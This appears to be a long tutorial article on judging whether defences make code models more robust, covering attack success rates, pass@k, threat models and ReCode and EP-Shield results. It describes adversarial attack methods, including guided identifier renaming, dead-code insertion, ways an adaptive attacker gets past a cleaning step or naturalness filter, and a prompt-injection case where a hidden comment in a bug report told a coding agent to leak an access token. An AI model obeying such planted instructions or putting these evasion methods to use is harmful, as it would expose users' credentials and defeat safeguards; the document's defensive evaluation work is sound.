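# How to tell whether a defence makes a code model more robust to adversarial inputs

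## Code models, adversarial inputs and the defences against them

A code model is a language model that writes, completes, summarises or checks computer programs. Some are small networks trained for a single job. Others are general systems such as GPT and Claude, which developers now also run as agents, programs that read a project's files, call the model and act on its output. Any of them can fail on an adversarial input, which is an input that someone has changed, by hand or with an automated search, so that the model gets wrong a task it would otherwise do correctly. Many of these changes, such as renaming a variable, would seem harmless to a programmer. A defence is any change to the model, its prompt or the system around it that is meant to make such failures rarer.

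People usually judge a defence by comparing the attack success rate (ASR) with and without it. The ASR is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended failure. For example, *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported a defensive prompt that reduced the ASR on GPT-4 from 21% to 4%.

A lower attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the defended model is harder to fool, but it can have other causes. The attack may have become weaker, because inputs altered to fool the undefended model can fail against a defended model that a fresh attack would still break. The set of attacked inputs may also have changed, because testers often attack only the inputs that a model handles correctly to begin with. Suppose an undefended model gets 80 of 100 functions right and an attack breaks 17 of those, an ASR of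 21%. A defended model that gets only 50 right and loses 2 of them has an ASR of 4%, but it is less useful, keeping 48 correct answers under attack where the undefended model kept 63. A model that refuses every request leaves nothing to attack. The difference may also be due to chance. On 24 attacked inputs, 21% is five successes and 4% is one, and since models usually pick their words partly at random, a second run with no defence might change the count by a few.

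### The tasks and their scores

What counts as a failure depends on the task. In code generation, the model receives a description of a function and writes the function; in completion, it also receives the first part of the code and writes the rest. Testers now score both mainly by running the resulting code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, established this approach with HumanEval, which contains 164 handwritten Python problems. Each problem has a signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a plain-English description at the top of the function) and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests.

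Because the model's output varies from one attempt to the next, the usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. The tester generates n programs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that pass, and computes:

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible draws of k programs in which every program fails. With 10 programs of which 3 pass, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. The simpler expression 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.83 for the same counts, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. For k = 1, both expressions equal c/n.

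When robustness is measured with pass@k, a large k can hide most of the damage an attack does. If an attack cuts the number of passing programs from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, pass@1 falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but pass@5 falls only from 1 to 0.92.

Older work compared the text of the output with a reference solution. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten code tasks, scored line completion by exact match and by edit similarity, which depends on how many single-character changes separate the output from the reference. But two programs can do the same thing with quite different text. If an edit to the prompt leads the model to write a correct program in another style, a text-matching score drops even though the program is still correct.

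In summarisation, the model reads a function and writes a sentence that describes it. The sentence can't be run against tests, so Lu and colleagues used a smoothed form of BLEU, which scores the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference description. BLEU is a continuous score, so researchers have to decide how large a drop counts as a successful attack. One older version of the task avoids this by having the model pick the function's name from a fixed list, so each answer is either right or wrong.

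In vulnerability detection, a model reads code and decides whether it contains a flaw that could be used to attack the software. Accuracy is a common score, but it can be misleading. In *SoK*, a survey of security in AI for code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) point to severe class imbalance in the benchmarks, and where flawed code is rare, a model that always answers "safe" looks accurate. Precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model flags) expose this failure. Agents are now given a harder version of the task. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) give an agent a whole codebase, and it must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one.

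Code search ranks a collection of code snippets by how well they match a query in ordinary language. The usual score, mean reciprocal rank, is the average over queries of 1 divided by the right snippet's rank, so a query scores 1 when the right snippet comes first and 1/4 when it comes fourth.

### Three edits to one function

Here is a short Python function that counts long words:

```python
def count_long(words, limit):
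    """Return how many words are longer than limit."""
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

And here is the same function after three meaning-preserving edits, that is, edits that leave its behaviour and the correct answer to the task as they were:

```python
def count_long(words, limit):
    """Count the words whose length exceeds limit."""
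    longest = 0
    if 1 > 2:
        words.sort()
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > limit:
            longest += 1
    return longest
```

The edited code renames the variable `total` to `longest` throughout, adds two lines of dead code, which never run because 1 is never greater than 2, and rewords the docstring without changing its request. A tester can apply these edits separately or together, and can choose the ones that suit the task. For summarisation, the docstring has to be removed because it gives the answer away. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a robustness benchmark for code generation, contains more than 30 edits of this general kind, including typing errors in the docstring, a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop, and tabs in place of spaces.

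A computer runs both versions identically, but a language model learns from code that people wrote, and people mostly choose names that fit what the code does. *When Names Disappear* (2025) separates what models draw from human-readable names from what they draw from the program's own logic. The names are often enough to get the right answer, so training rewards reliance on them. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) call excessive reliance on names "lexical overemphasis". They add that names are useful evidence, for human readers too, and that the fault lies in relying on a name when the code contradicts it. A summariser with this fault might describe the second version as finding the longest word.

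Dead code can mislead a model about what a function does. The model receives the call to `sort` as text along with the live lines, and unless it works out that the condition is false, the function appears to reorder its input. A detector might take the dead branch as evidence of a flaw or of a safety check. Rewording the docstring probably exploits unfamiliar phrasing, since a model may have seen one wording of a request far more often than another.

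### Ways of making attacks

Making random edits takes the least computation. Wang and colleagues generate several random versions of each prompt without querying the model, and count a problem as solved only if the model solves every version. The share of problems solved is the robust pass rate. Random edits resemble the variation that ordinary users produce, but they poorly approximate an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

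Such an opponent can use the model's outputs to guide a search. In a typical renaming attack, the attacker removes each variable name in turn and notes how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. Starting with the most influential name, they try substitutes and keep the most damaging one. They continue through the names until the answer flips or the attack budget (the number of edits, queries or attempts, or the amount of computing, allowed) runs out. MHM and ALERT, which *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) lists among the established attacks on code models, both use the model's outputs to guide the search. MHM samples candidate names at random and accepts or rejects them based on the model's response, while ALERT uses an evolutionary search. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, distinguish searches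 that use confidence scores from searches that use only the final answer. The second kind needs less access, so it is more realistic against a commercial service.

An attacker who holds the model's weights can do better than trial and error. The gradient, the set of slopes that training itself uses, tells the attacker in which direction a change to the input would hurt the model most. Code is awkward for this method because a name cannot change by a hundredth. Zhang and colleagues describe a solution from 2021 by Srikant and others, who split the problem into choosing the places to edit and choosing the token (a word or word fragment) to put in each. In simplified form the attacker solves:

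minimise L( (1 − z)·P + z·u ), where every entry of z is 0 or 1 and at most k entries are 1

P is the program as a sequence of tokens, z marks the places to change, u holds the new tokens, and L is a number that falls as the model's answer gets worse. The limit k is the attack budget. The solver lets the yes-or-no choices take values in between, follows the gradient, and then converts the result back to whole tokens.

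An attacker cannot access the weights of a large commercial model, and searching directly for inputs that fool it can cost a lot. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead runs the gradient search on a small model of their own and submits the resulting programs to the large one, hoping that both rely on the same superficial cues. This costs little, but the search does not use the large model, so a failed transfer attack gives little evidence of how that model would fare against a direct attack.

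Coding agents can also be attacked without any edit to the program. According to *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned code repositories, an agent joins its system prompt, any rules files and the user's request into one text before it first calls the model, then adds the files and messages it reads as it works. The model receives all of this as a single stream of tokens and has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. An outsider can therefore plant instructions in a file for the agent to read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) describe a bug report from July 2026 for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The report looked ordinary on GitHub but contained a hidden HTML comment that told the project's own agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

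*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies planted instructions as indirect prompt injection and separates them from evasion, its term for small input changes that cause wrong predictions. It also makes sense to measure the two separately, because an agent can carry out an attacker's instruction and still complete the user's task perfectly. A test with renamed variables checks whether the answer stays correct, while a test with planted instructions checks whether the agent follows them.

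### Families of defence

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model further on altered examples paired with correct answers, so that it gives the same summary whether the code uses the name `total` or `longest`. Yang and colleagues distinguish it from strict adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the current model throughout training and requires much more computation. A model fine-tuned on a fixed collection of examples may learn those particular edits and little else.

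Defensive prompts warn the model that the code may contain misleading names or dead branches, show it examples, or instruct it to undo such changes before it answers. They do not change the model's weights, which suits customers of commercial models, who cannot retrain them.

Cleaning changes the input before it reaches the model. A program can delete unreachable branches, replace every variable name with a neutral one such as `arg0`, or strip hidden comments from a bug report. Neutral names, however, remove accurate hints along with misleading ones. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) recommend a related step, input validation, which filters out suspicious inputs. This is a form of detection, in which a detector flags an input and the system then abstains or hands the case to a person. Yang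 and colleagues describe one detector that adds random noise to the code and checks whether the model's answer changes, on the theory that an answer produced by an attack changes easily. Abstention makes a defence harder to score, because refusing a harmless input is also a failure, and an ASR does not measure it.

Some defences are entirely outside the model. Chen and colleagues ran generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with firewall rules that block nearly all network connections, to limit the damage a harmful program could do. Similarly, a developer can give an agent a token that lets it read a repository but not write to it. These measures work even when an attack on the model succeeds, so they provide no evidence about the model's robustness. Of all these defences, only fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is inaccurate to report that the model became more robust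 after someone put a filter in front of it.

### Static, transfer, held-out and adaptive attacks

Four terms describe how an attack relates to the model and the defence under test. A static attack set is a collection of adversarial inputs made once and replayed unchanged against every model. A transfer attack is built against one model and used against another. A held-out attack is a kind of attack that was not used to build or tune the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and run against the defended system itself.

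The terms can overlap. If an attacker builds adversarial programs using a small model and saves them to a file, they are both a transfer attack and a static set. An attack can also be held out without being adaptive. For example, if the defender fine-tuned on renamed variables, an attack that inserts dead code is held out, but the attacker may know nothing about the defence.

The demand for adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires anyone proposing a defence to attempt an adaptive attack on it, and to try again whenever the defence changes. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that the attacker should have access to the full defence. For the word-counting function, suppose the defence is a cleaning step that deletes any branch whose condition compares two constants, so `if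 1 > 2` no longer works. An adaptive attacker reads the rule and writes `if limit > limit` instead, which is also false but isn't deleted.

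## Stating the claim and checking that the altered inputs are fair

A defence can make a model better at coping with renamed variables but worse at coping with reworded docstrings. Whether such a model is "more robust" depends on what the attacker can do, so the claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. Without a threat model, the defender can dismiss every successful attack as out of scope, or a critic can refute the claim trivially by deleting most of the prompt and showing that the model no longer completes it correctly.

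### What a threat model for code contains

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Someone trying to get flawed code past a vulnerability detector needs the detector to answer "safe", and gains nothing from a false alarm on good code. A test that counts both errors as successful attacks doesn't measure how well a defence stops this attacker.

Security researchers follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A cleaning step that draws fresh random variable names for every input meets both conditions. A fixed list of suspicious names fails the second, since an attacker can submit names and watch which ones the system changes.

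Permitted edits are harder to specify for code than for images, where researchers usually limit how much each pixel's value may change. Changing `>` to `>=` adds one character but alters what a program does, while renaming a variable throughout a long file can change hundreds of characters without affecting the program's behaviour. A threat model for code therefore has to specify which kinds of edit are allowed and how many of each.

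The limit on queries matters too. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluate-and-Purify* that the renaming attack ALERT used an average of more than 2,000 queries per example on one task. If a tester stops ALERT after 100 queries, a low attack success rate may result only from the early stop.

Here is a claim for a code-completion model with all of these parts filled in:

> Model D is model M after adversarial fine-tuning. For each of the 164 HumanEval problems, both models complete the function from its signature, its docstring and the first half of the reference solution, always choosing the most likely next token. An attacker tries to make the completed function fail at least one unit test. The attacker knows the fine-tuning method and data, and sees the model's completions but not its weights or probabilities. In each problem, the attacker may rename up to three local variables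 to any valid unused name, insert up to two blocks of code that never run, and query the model up to 500 times. The attack is run from scratch against each model. On the problems that both models solve unaltered, its success rate is at least 10 percentage points lower against D than against M. D's pass@1 on the unaltered problems is at most 2 percentage points below M's.

The figures are placeholders, but a tester should choose the real ones before running any tests. If the attack broke 30% of the shared problems for M and 25% for D, the claim would be false. An attacker who reworded the docstrings could not refute the claim, because it doesn't cover docstrings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that critics should respect such limits when they claim to have broken a defence. It adds that a successful attack from outside the threat model is still worth reporting, since it may show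 that the defence has little practical use.

### Ordinary noise and an attacker who searches

Many tests of code models use typos, reformatting and other accidental changes. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) examines "natural or accidental variations" in prompts. Wang and colleagues left model-guided attacks out of ReCode because they take more computation and their edits are hard to keep natural. Robustness to noise is useful, and it may be the right claim to test if a team's users mostly make typos.

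A search can find failures that a few random changes miss. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the permitted renamings makes a model fail on a particular problem. A test with five random renamings has about a 10% chance of including a harmful one (1 − 0.98^5), while an attacker who tries 200 at random has about a 98% chance of finding one. Choosing names deliberately helps the attacker further. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) renamed identifiers in files that six coding agents then completed. On average, the agents wrote a chosen type of security flaw about 12% of the time with random names, about 7% with neutral names, and about 31% with names that an attacking agent had picked and tested in at most ten rounds.

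### The correct answer after an edit

For a vulnerability detector, a meaning-preserving edit leaves the correct answer exactly as it was. Completion is less simple, because the new code has to fit the code already there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, a training method for code-generation models, give a formal treatment. Write p for the prompt, c for its correct completion, T for an edit, and Cor(…) for "this program passes all the tests". A kind of edit is context-free if, for every edit T of that kind,

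Cor( T(p) + c )

so that the old completion still works after the edited prompt. It is context-sensitive if, for every T,

Cor( T(p) + T(c) ) and not Cor( T(p) + c )

so that the completion works only after a matching change. In both cases, a model f is robust to the edits if Cor( T(p) + f(T(p)) ) holds for every T, meaning that whatever it writes after the edited prompt has to pass the tests.

Their example is a HumanEval problem that asks for the largest number below n that divides n evenly. The prompt includes the first line of the solution:

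```python
    for i in reversed(range(n)):
```

and the correct completion is

```python
        if n % i == 0:
            return i
```

Renaming `i` to `b` in the prompt changes the start of the loop to `for b in reversed(range(n)):`. The old completion then refers to a variable that no longer exists, and Python stops with an error. The model now has to write `if n % b == 0` and `return b`. Keeping the same output after the edit is therefore a failure here, although it would be a success for a detector.

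Whether a renaming is context-sensitive depends on both the edit and where the prompt ends. If the missing lines never use the renamed variable, the old completion still works, but otherwise the completion needs the new name. Unit tests handle both cases. A score that compares the output with the text of the old completion may favour a model that writes `i` by default over one that uses the new name given in the prompt.

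Some edits require changes elsewhere in the test. If a tester renames the function from `largest_divisor` to `largestDivisor`, the unit tests have to use the new name too, or every solution fails. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), which tests tools that revise Java code in response to a reviewer's comment, also applies each renaming to the comment, since otherwise the comment could refer to a variable that the code no longer contains.

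### Prompts that no longer ask for the same thing

The context-free condition doesn't rule out docstring edits that make the request meaningless. A docstring doesn't run, so the old completion passes the tests however badly the edit garbles the description. *CodeFort* illustrates a context-free edit by changing "smaller than n" to "modest than n", which makes no sense.

Wang and colleagues therefore had five annotators who knew Python compare 150 pairs of original and altered prompts and rate the meaning of each pair as totally changed, slightly changed or exactly preserved. Of these pairs, 100 came from MBPP (a set of 974 short Python problems) and 50 from HumanEval. At least three of the five annotators chose "exactly preserved" for 90% of the pairs, though the paper's summary gives the share as over 90%. Agreement between the annotators was moderate (a Fleiss kappa of 0.52, where 1 is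 perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). With a sample of 150 pairs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 84% to 94%.

The remaining tenth matters. One of the benchmark's own examples is a request for all words at least four characters long in a string. Synonym substitution changed the wording to "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". "Chain" can be a synonym for "string" in other contexts, but in programming a string is a piece of text. Wang and colleagues protected the names of functions, variables and types from these edits, but not the ordinary word "string". They also measured the similarity of the docstrings automatically, and the average was 0.93 out of 1. Such scores are a weak check on meaning, since "at least 4" and "at most 4" are similar phrases that describe different programs.

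Broken versions affect a robust pass rate especially badly, because a single one can make a model fail the whole problem. If each of five versions had an independent 10% chance of being broken, 41% of problems would have at least one broken version. The share of problems failed for this reason is probably lower, because faults tend to cluster in a few kinds of edit and models can sometimes solve a broken prompt.

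Models can often guess the answer to a broken prompt because the function's name is usually still there, many prompts include worked examples, and the model may have seen the problem before. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier findings that HumanEval and MBPP overlap heavily with the data used to train language models. If both models failed on every broken prompt, the effect on a before-and-after comparison would be modest, since the failures would only lower the maximum score and make any real gain look slightly smaller.

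Suppose 10 of 100 altered prompts are broken. The undefended model solves 60 of the 90 fair prompts and 1 of the broken ones, scoring 61%. The defended model solves the same 60 fair prompts and 7 of the broken ones, scoring 67%. The defence appears to add six percentage points, but all six come from prompts without a clear right answer. If the defence taught the model to work out the intended meaning from the examples, that is a real skill, but not the one the test was meant to measure. If it taught the model to produce the familiar solution regardless of the prompt, the defence did harm even though the score rose.

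This kind of harm is well known from image classifiers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within a set limit could alter its answer. They then made changes within that limit that, according to human judges, turned one digit into another. The classifier had learned to ignore such changes, so it agreed with the judges on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by a person.

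Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, built a test of this kind for code. They altered one piece of logic in each reference solution, wrote a new description to match, and checked whether models adapted or went back to something like the old solution. Their index multiplies the average similarity between the new answers and the old solutions by the relative fall in pass@1, so it is high only if the model fails more often and its answers still resemble the old solutions. For a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, the index fell to zero on the easier of two benchmarks but stayed well above zero on the harder one. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of 7-billion-parameter models raised their accuracy on the original tasks and could also raise the index substantially on held-out tasks. This suggests a possible risk for adversarial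 fine-tuning but doesn't establish one, because the training examples were not adversarial and the models are small by late-2026 standards.

A tester can use the same method with little effort. For the word-counting function, one altered docstring might ask for words "whose length exceeds limit", which leaves the required behaviour unchanged, and another for words "at least as long as limit", which requires `>=` in place of `>`. A defended model should write code that behaves the same as before for the first docstring and differently for the second. The tester should report the two scores in separate columns, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

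### Edits to code that change what it does

A computer can check code edits, but researchers have not always run such checks. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) applied 39 kinds of edit from four published collections to C and C++ functions. Each kind was supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, but when they read up to 20 results for each, they found that 23 kinds had changed what some function did. One edit moved the declaration of a variable `i` inside a `for` loop, although a later loop still used `i`.

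Hort and colleagues rejected a kind of edit if it produced even one faulty result, so the figure doesn't mean that most of the altered programs were wrong. Some of the faults also came from applying an edit to code its makers had not planned for, such as functions with embedded assembly language. None of the 16 edits that passed came from NatGen, the collection from which ReCode took its dead-code, operand-swapping and loop-switching edits. ReCode applies those edits to Python, where they may work better, but they still need to be checked there.

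An attack that searches for damaging edits tends to select ones that change the code's behaviour. It keeps any edit that causes a failure, and these edits easily cause one because the model's answer is compared with the correct answer for the original code. A 2% fault rate among random edits can therefore become a much higher rate among successful attacks. To address this, the search algorithm in *Auto-SPT* (2025) looks for the most damaging combination of edits but keeps only candidates that pass an equivalence checker, a program that decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

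### EP-Shield and the problem of odd names

An edit can preserve a program's behaviour and still be one that no programmer would make. Mu and colleagues studied how often renaming attacks produce such edits. They ran four attacks, including MHM and ALERT, against three small code models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) on summarisation, vulnerability detection and clone detection (recognising that two pieces of code do the same thing). GPT-4 scored each successful adversarial example from 1 to 5 for naturalness, based on whether the new names suited their roles and looked like an experienced programmer's choice. It gave a 2 to an example in which an attack had changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and `copy` to `create`.

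The average scores were 1.16 for MHM, 1.18 for an attack called WIR, 1.94 for ALERT, which was designed to choose natural names, and 2.33 for Beam-Attack. Mu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the examples from leading attacks are detectable. But the share varies a good deal, and in summarisation only 53% to 57% of Beam-Attack's examples scored 2 or less. GPT-4's task was also easier than a real detector's would be, because the prompt included both the original and altered code and labelled which was which. Six programmers who rated the same kind of material broadly agreed with GPT-4's scores, though on ALERT's examples they gave exactly the same score only about half the time.

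Mu and colleagues built a defence called EP-Shield on this finding. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-4's judgements and repairs to score code for naturalness and replace names that looked wrong before the code reached the model under attack. When that model was CodeBERT, EP-Shield restored the correct answer for 99% of successful attacks in clone detection, 96% in vulnerability detection and 91% in summarisation, compared with 89%, 92% and 75% for adversarial fine-tuning. As the paper describes it, the test examples were the unused half of a dataset from which the team had already removed the cases GPT-4 failed to repair, which would tend to raise EP-Shield's figures. When used as a detector with a threshold of 2, EP-Shield also flagged 4% to 9% of clean examples as attacks, depending on the task.

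Whether odd names make a test unfair depends on the threat model. If the attacker is hiding a flaw in code that a person will review, a variable called `swapBlace` would draw attention. For a claim about this attacker, most of these adversarial examples should be excluded. Including them makes the undefended model's attack success rate too high and credits EP-Shield with stopping attacks that a reviewer might have stopped anyway. If nobody will read the code, odd names are fair, and filtering them out is useful for as long as attackers keep using them.

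There is little reason to expect EP-Shield to catch misleading names. It looks for names that seem wrong, and a misleading name can seem right, as `longest` does in the word-counting function. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study on Claude Opus 4.6, found that when the model rebuilt readable code from a deliberately scrambled version, it kept names that were wrong but plausible. The study also cites earlier work on small models in which misleading names did more damage than random strings.

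Mu and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the cleaning step. They tested EP-Shield against RNNS, a renaming attack that was absent from the training data, and it restored 87% to 99.5% of the answers in vulnerability detection. But RNNS was not designed to get past a naturalness check. The paper suggests using EP-Shield's score as a constraint on future attacks. An attacker could do this by discarding every candidate name that scores below 4 and searching among the rest. Until someone runs this attack, EP-Shield's robustness to an attacker who knows about it is unknown.

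### Checking the inputs before the comparison

The simplest check is to compile or parse every edited program. *Consistent or Sensitive?* parses its Java code and rejects anything ungrammatical. It also compiles the results, verifies that behaviour is unchanged, and manually reviews more than 100 methods with their altered versions. A prompt that contains half a function won't run by itself, so the tester should join it to the reference completion, apply any renaming there too, and run the combined code.

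The next step is to run the original and edited programs on the same inputs and compare what they do. HumanEval's handful of tests per problem is too few for this, and a few hundred randomly generated inputs take very little compute. The comparison should cover errors and side effects as well as return values. Suppose a slip in the dead-code edit produced `if 1 < 2` instead of `if 1 > 2`. The word-counting function would now sort the caller's list every time it ran but still return the right count, so a test that checked only the count would miss the mistake.

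Human readers need to check the altered descriptions. It helps to show them only the altered docstring and ask what the function should do, because a reader who has just seen the original will mentally correct "chain" to "string". The readers should not know which models succeeded on which prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took this precaution with the four programmers who reviewed their rewritten tasks. The sample should cover each kind of edit separately, since an average over thirty kinds can hide one bad one. If readers find no faults in 60 examples of one kind, its true fault rate is probably below 5%.

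The tester then has to remove invalid items for every model, preferably before anyone has seen a result. If the tester rechecks only the prompts that the defended model failed on, removing the invalid ones will raise its score even if every removal is justified. The tester also needs to recalculate the clean scores on the remaining problems. If the score is a robust pass rate, the tester should replace each invalid version with a new valid one, because a problem with three versions is easier to pass than one with five. A search-based attack produces different inputs for each model, so there is no shared list of items to remove. The tester can instead run the same validity check on every candidate, count invalid ones as failed attempts by the attacker, and let the attack continue until its budget runs out.

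## Measuring the model before and after

Once the altered inputs are fair, a before-and-after comparison needs four scores: the model's performance on unaltered inputs and under attack, each measured with and without the defence. Without the undefended model's two scores, readers can't tell whether there was a weakness to fix. They also need the defended model's score on unaltered inputs to see how much the defence reduced performance there.

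Some published comparisons leave out the last of these. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* tested a cleaning step in which Magicoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, corrected the spelling and grammar of altered docstrings before writing the code. The study scored Magicoder on the original docstrings, on the altered ones, and on the altered ones after repair, but not on the original ones after repair. In Java, the repair step turned an average of 7.4% of cases from failures into passes and 5.8% from passes into failures, a net gain of 1.6 percentage points. In practice, it would also process docstrings with nothing wrong, and if most of the docstrings users write are like that, a small loss on them could outweigh this gain.

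### The denominator of an attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is a share, and researchers disagree about what it should be a share of. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers, counts only the items that the model gets right before the attack. If the attacker leaves the other items alone, this ASR fits together with the accuracy scores:

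accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which attacks systems that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, measures attack success as a share of all test signals. A signal that the system already misidentified can count as a success. *EaTVul* (2024), an attack on vulnerability detectors, reports the share of crafted adversarial samples that fool the detector, so the result also depends on which samples the attacker chose to craft.

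The choice can reverse a conclusion. When the earlier pair of models was tested on 100 functions, an attack broke 17 of the undefended model's 80 correct answers and 2 of the defended model's 50. Suppose the undefended model also answered those 50 functions correctly, and the attack broke 5 of its answers on them.

| Wrong answers under attack, as a share of | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
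| all 100 functions | 37% | 52% |
| the 80 that the undefended model gets right | 21% | 40% |
| the 50 that the defended model gets right | 10% | 4% |
| the functions that each model gets right itself | 21% | 4% |

The defence looks harmful in the first two rows because they also count functions that the defended model gets wrong without any attack. The last row is the usual comparison, and it makes the defence look better than it is. The undefended model is scored on 80 functions, including 30 that the defended model gets wrong without any attack, and these are probably the harder ones. On the 50 functions that both models get right, the ASR falls from 10% to 4%, so most of the apparent improvement from 21% to 4% comes from the change in the set of functions. The shared set gives the fairest measure of resistance to the attack, but a report also needs both models' clean scores, because the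 shared set leaves out the functions that the defended model no longer gets right.

Estimating an ASR from overall accuracy before and after an attack is also risky. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared such estimates with the true ASR for 36 image models under 19 attacks. The estimates were too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, because models correctly classified some images after the attack that they had misclassified before, which offset part of the drop in accuracy. Code models also sometimes solve an altered prompt after failing the original.

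### ReCode's three measures

The robust pass rate is one of three measures that Wang and colleagues define in ReCode. With N problems, s altered prompts for each problem and kind of edit, and one program per prompt, they are:

robust pass = (problems solved under all s altered prompts) / N

robust drop = (pass@1 − robust pass) / pass@1

robust relative = (problems lost + problems gained) / N

A problem is lost if the model solves the original prompt but fails at least one altered version, and gained if it fails the original but solves at least one altered version. Relative drop is the fall from clean to attacked performance, divided by clean performance. Robust drop is a form of relative drop.

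Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems from the original prompts. It solves all five altered versions of 40 of those 70. Of the 30 problems it first failed, it solves at least one altered version of 10, but never all five. Robust pass is then 40%, and robust drop is (70 − 40)/70, or 42.9%. Robust relative counts the 30 problems lost and the 10 gained, which gives (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. If the model solved all five versions of three of the gained problems, robust pass would be 43% and robust drop 38.6%, while robust relative would stay at 40%.

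When the model writes n programs for each prompt, the formula for robust pass has the same form as the one for pass@k:

robust pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) ]

The tester numbers the programs for each altered prompt from 1 to n, and r counts the numbers for which all s prompts have a correct program. Wang and colleagues used 100 programs per prompt and one altered version per problem, and found that robust drop hardly changed as k grew, while robust relative rose. Their models were weak enough that the clean and attacked scores rose together, so a large k did not hide the damage the way it can with a strong model.

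A defence can reduce a model's relative drop, the share of its clean score that it loses under attack, just by lowering the clean score. For example, a model that solves 80% of problems without an attack and 60% under attack has a relative drop of 25%. If a defence changes these scores to 50% and 45%, the relative drop is only 10%, yet the defended model solves fewer problems with or without an attack.

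Robust relative has a similar weakness, because a model that solves nothing, with or without edits, scores zero, the best possible score. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three measures, which helps in this example because robust pass falls from 60% to 45%.

### Failures that happen without any edit

A robust pass rate falls as s rises, so rates measured at different values of s aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues varied s from 1 to 10 for the largest model they tested and saw larger drops at higher values. They recommend five as a compromise between the amount of computation the test needs and its strength.

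Part of this decline can occur even if the edits have no effect. Suppose a model solves any version of any prompt with probability 0.9, independently each time and regardless of wording. Its chance of solving all ten versions of a prompt is 0.9^10, or 35%. Against a clean score of 90%, this is a robust drop of 61%. With five versions the drop would be 34%, and with one it would be zero.

To separate the two causes, let p be the chance that the model solves a problem's original prompt on one run. If the edits make no difference, every altered version has the same chance p, and the expected scores are:

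pass@1 = average of p

robust pass = average of p^s

For s above 1, p^s is smaller than p unless p is 0 or 1. Robust drop compares these two quantities, so it is positive whenever the model passes some problems on only some attempts. To correct for this, the tester replaces the clean score with one based on the same number of attempts, running the unaltered prompt s times and counting the problem as solved only if all s programs pass. The expected value of this null comparison is also the average of p^s. If the edits have no effect, the gap between it and robust pass is zero on average, so a gap larger than chance would produce shows a real effect.

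The null comparison has to be run because its result can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. If a model solves every problem 90% of the time, noise alone would give it a robust drop of 61% over ten runs. A model that always solves 80 of 100 problems and solves the other 20 half the time also has a pass@1 of 90%, but it would solve about 80% of the problems in all ten runs, so its drop from noise would be 11%. *A Multi-Language Perspective* used 140 altered prompts per problem, and a null comparison for its worst-of-five scores would have added only five runs per problem.

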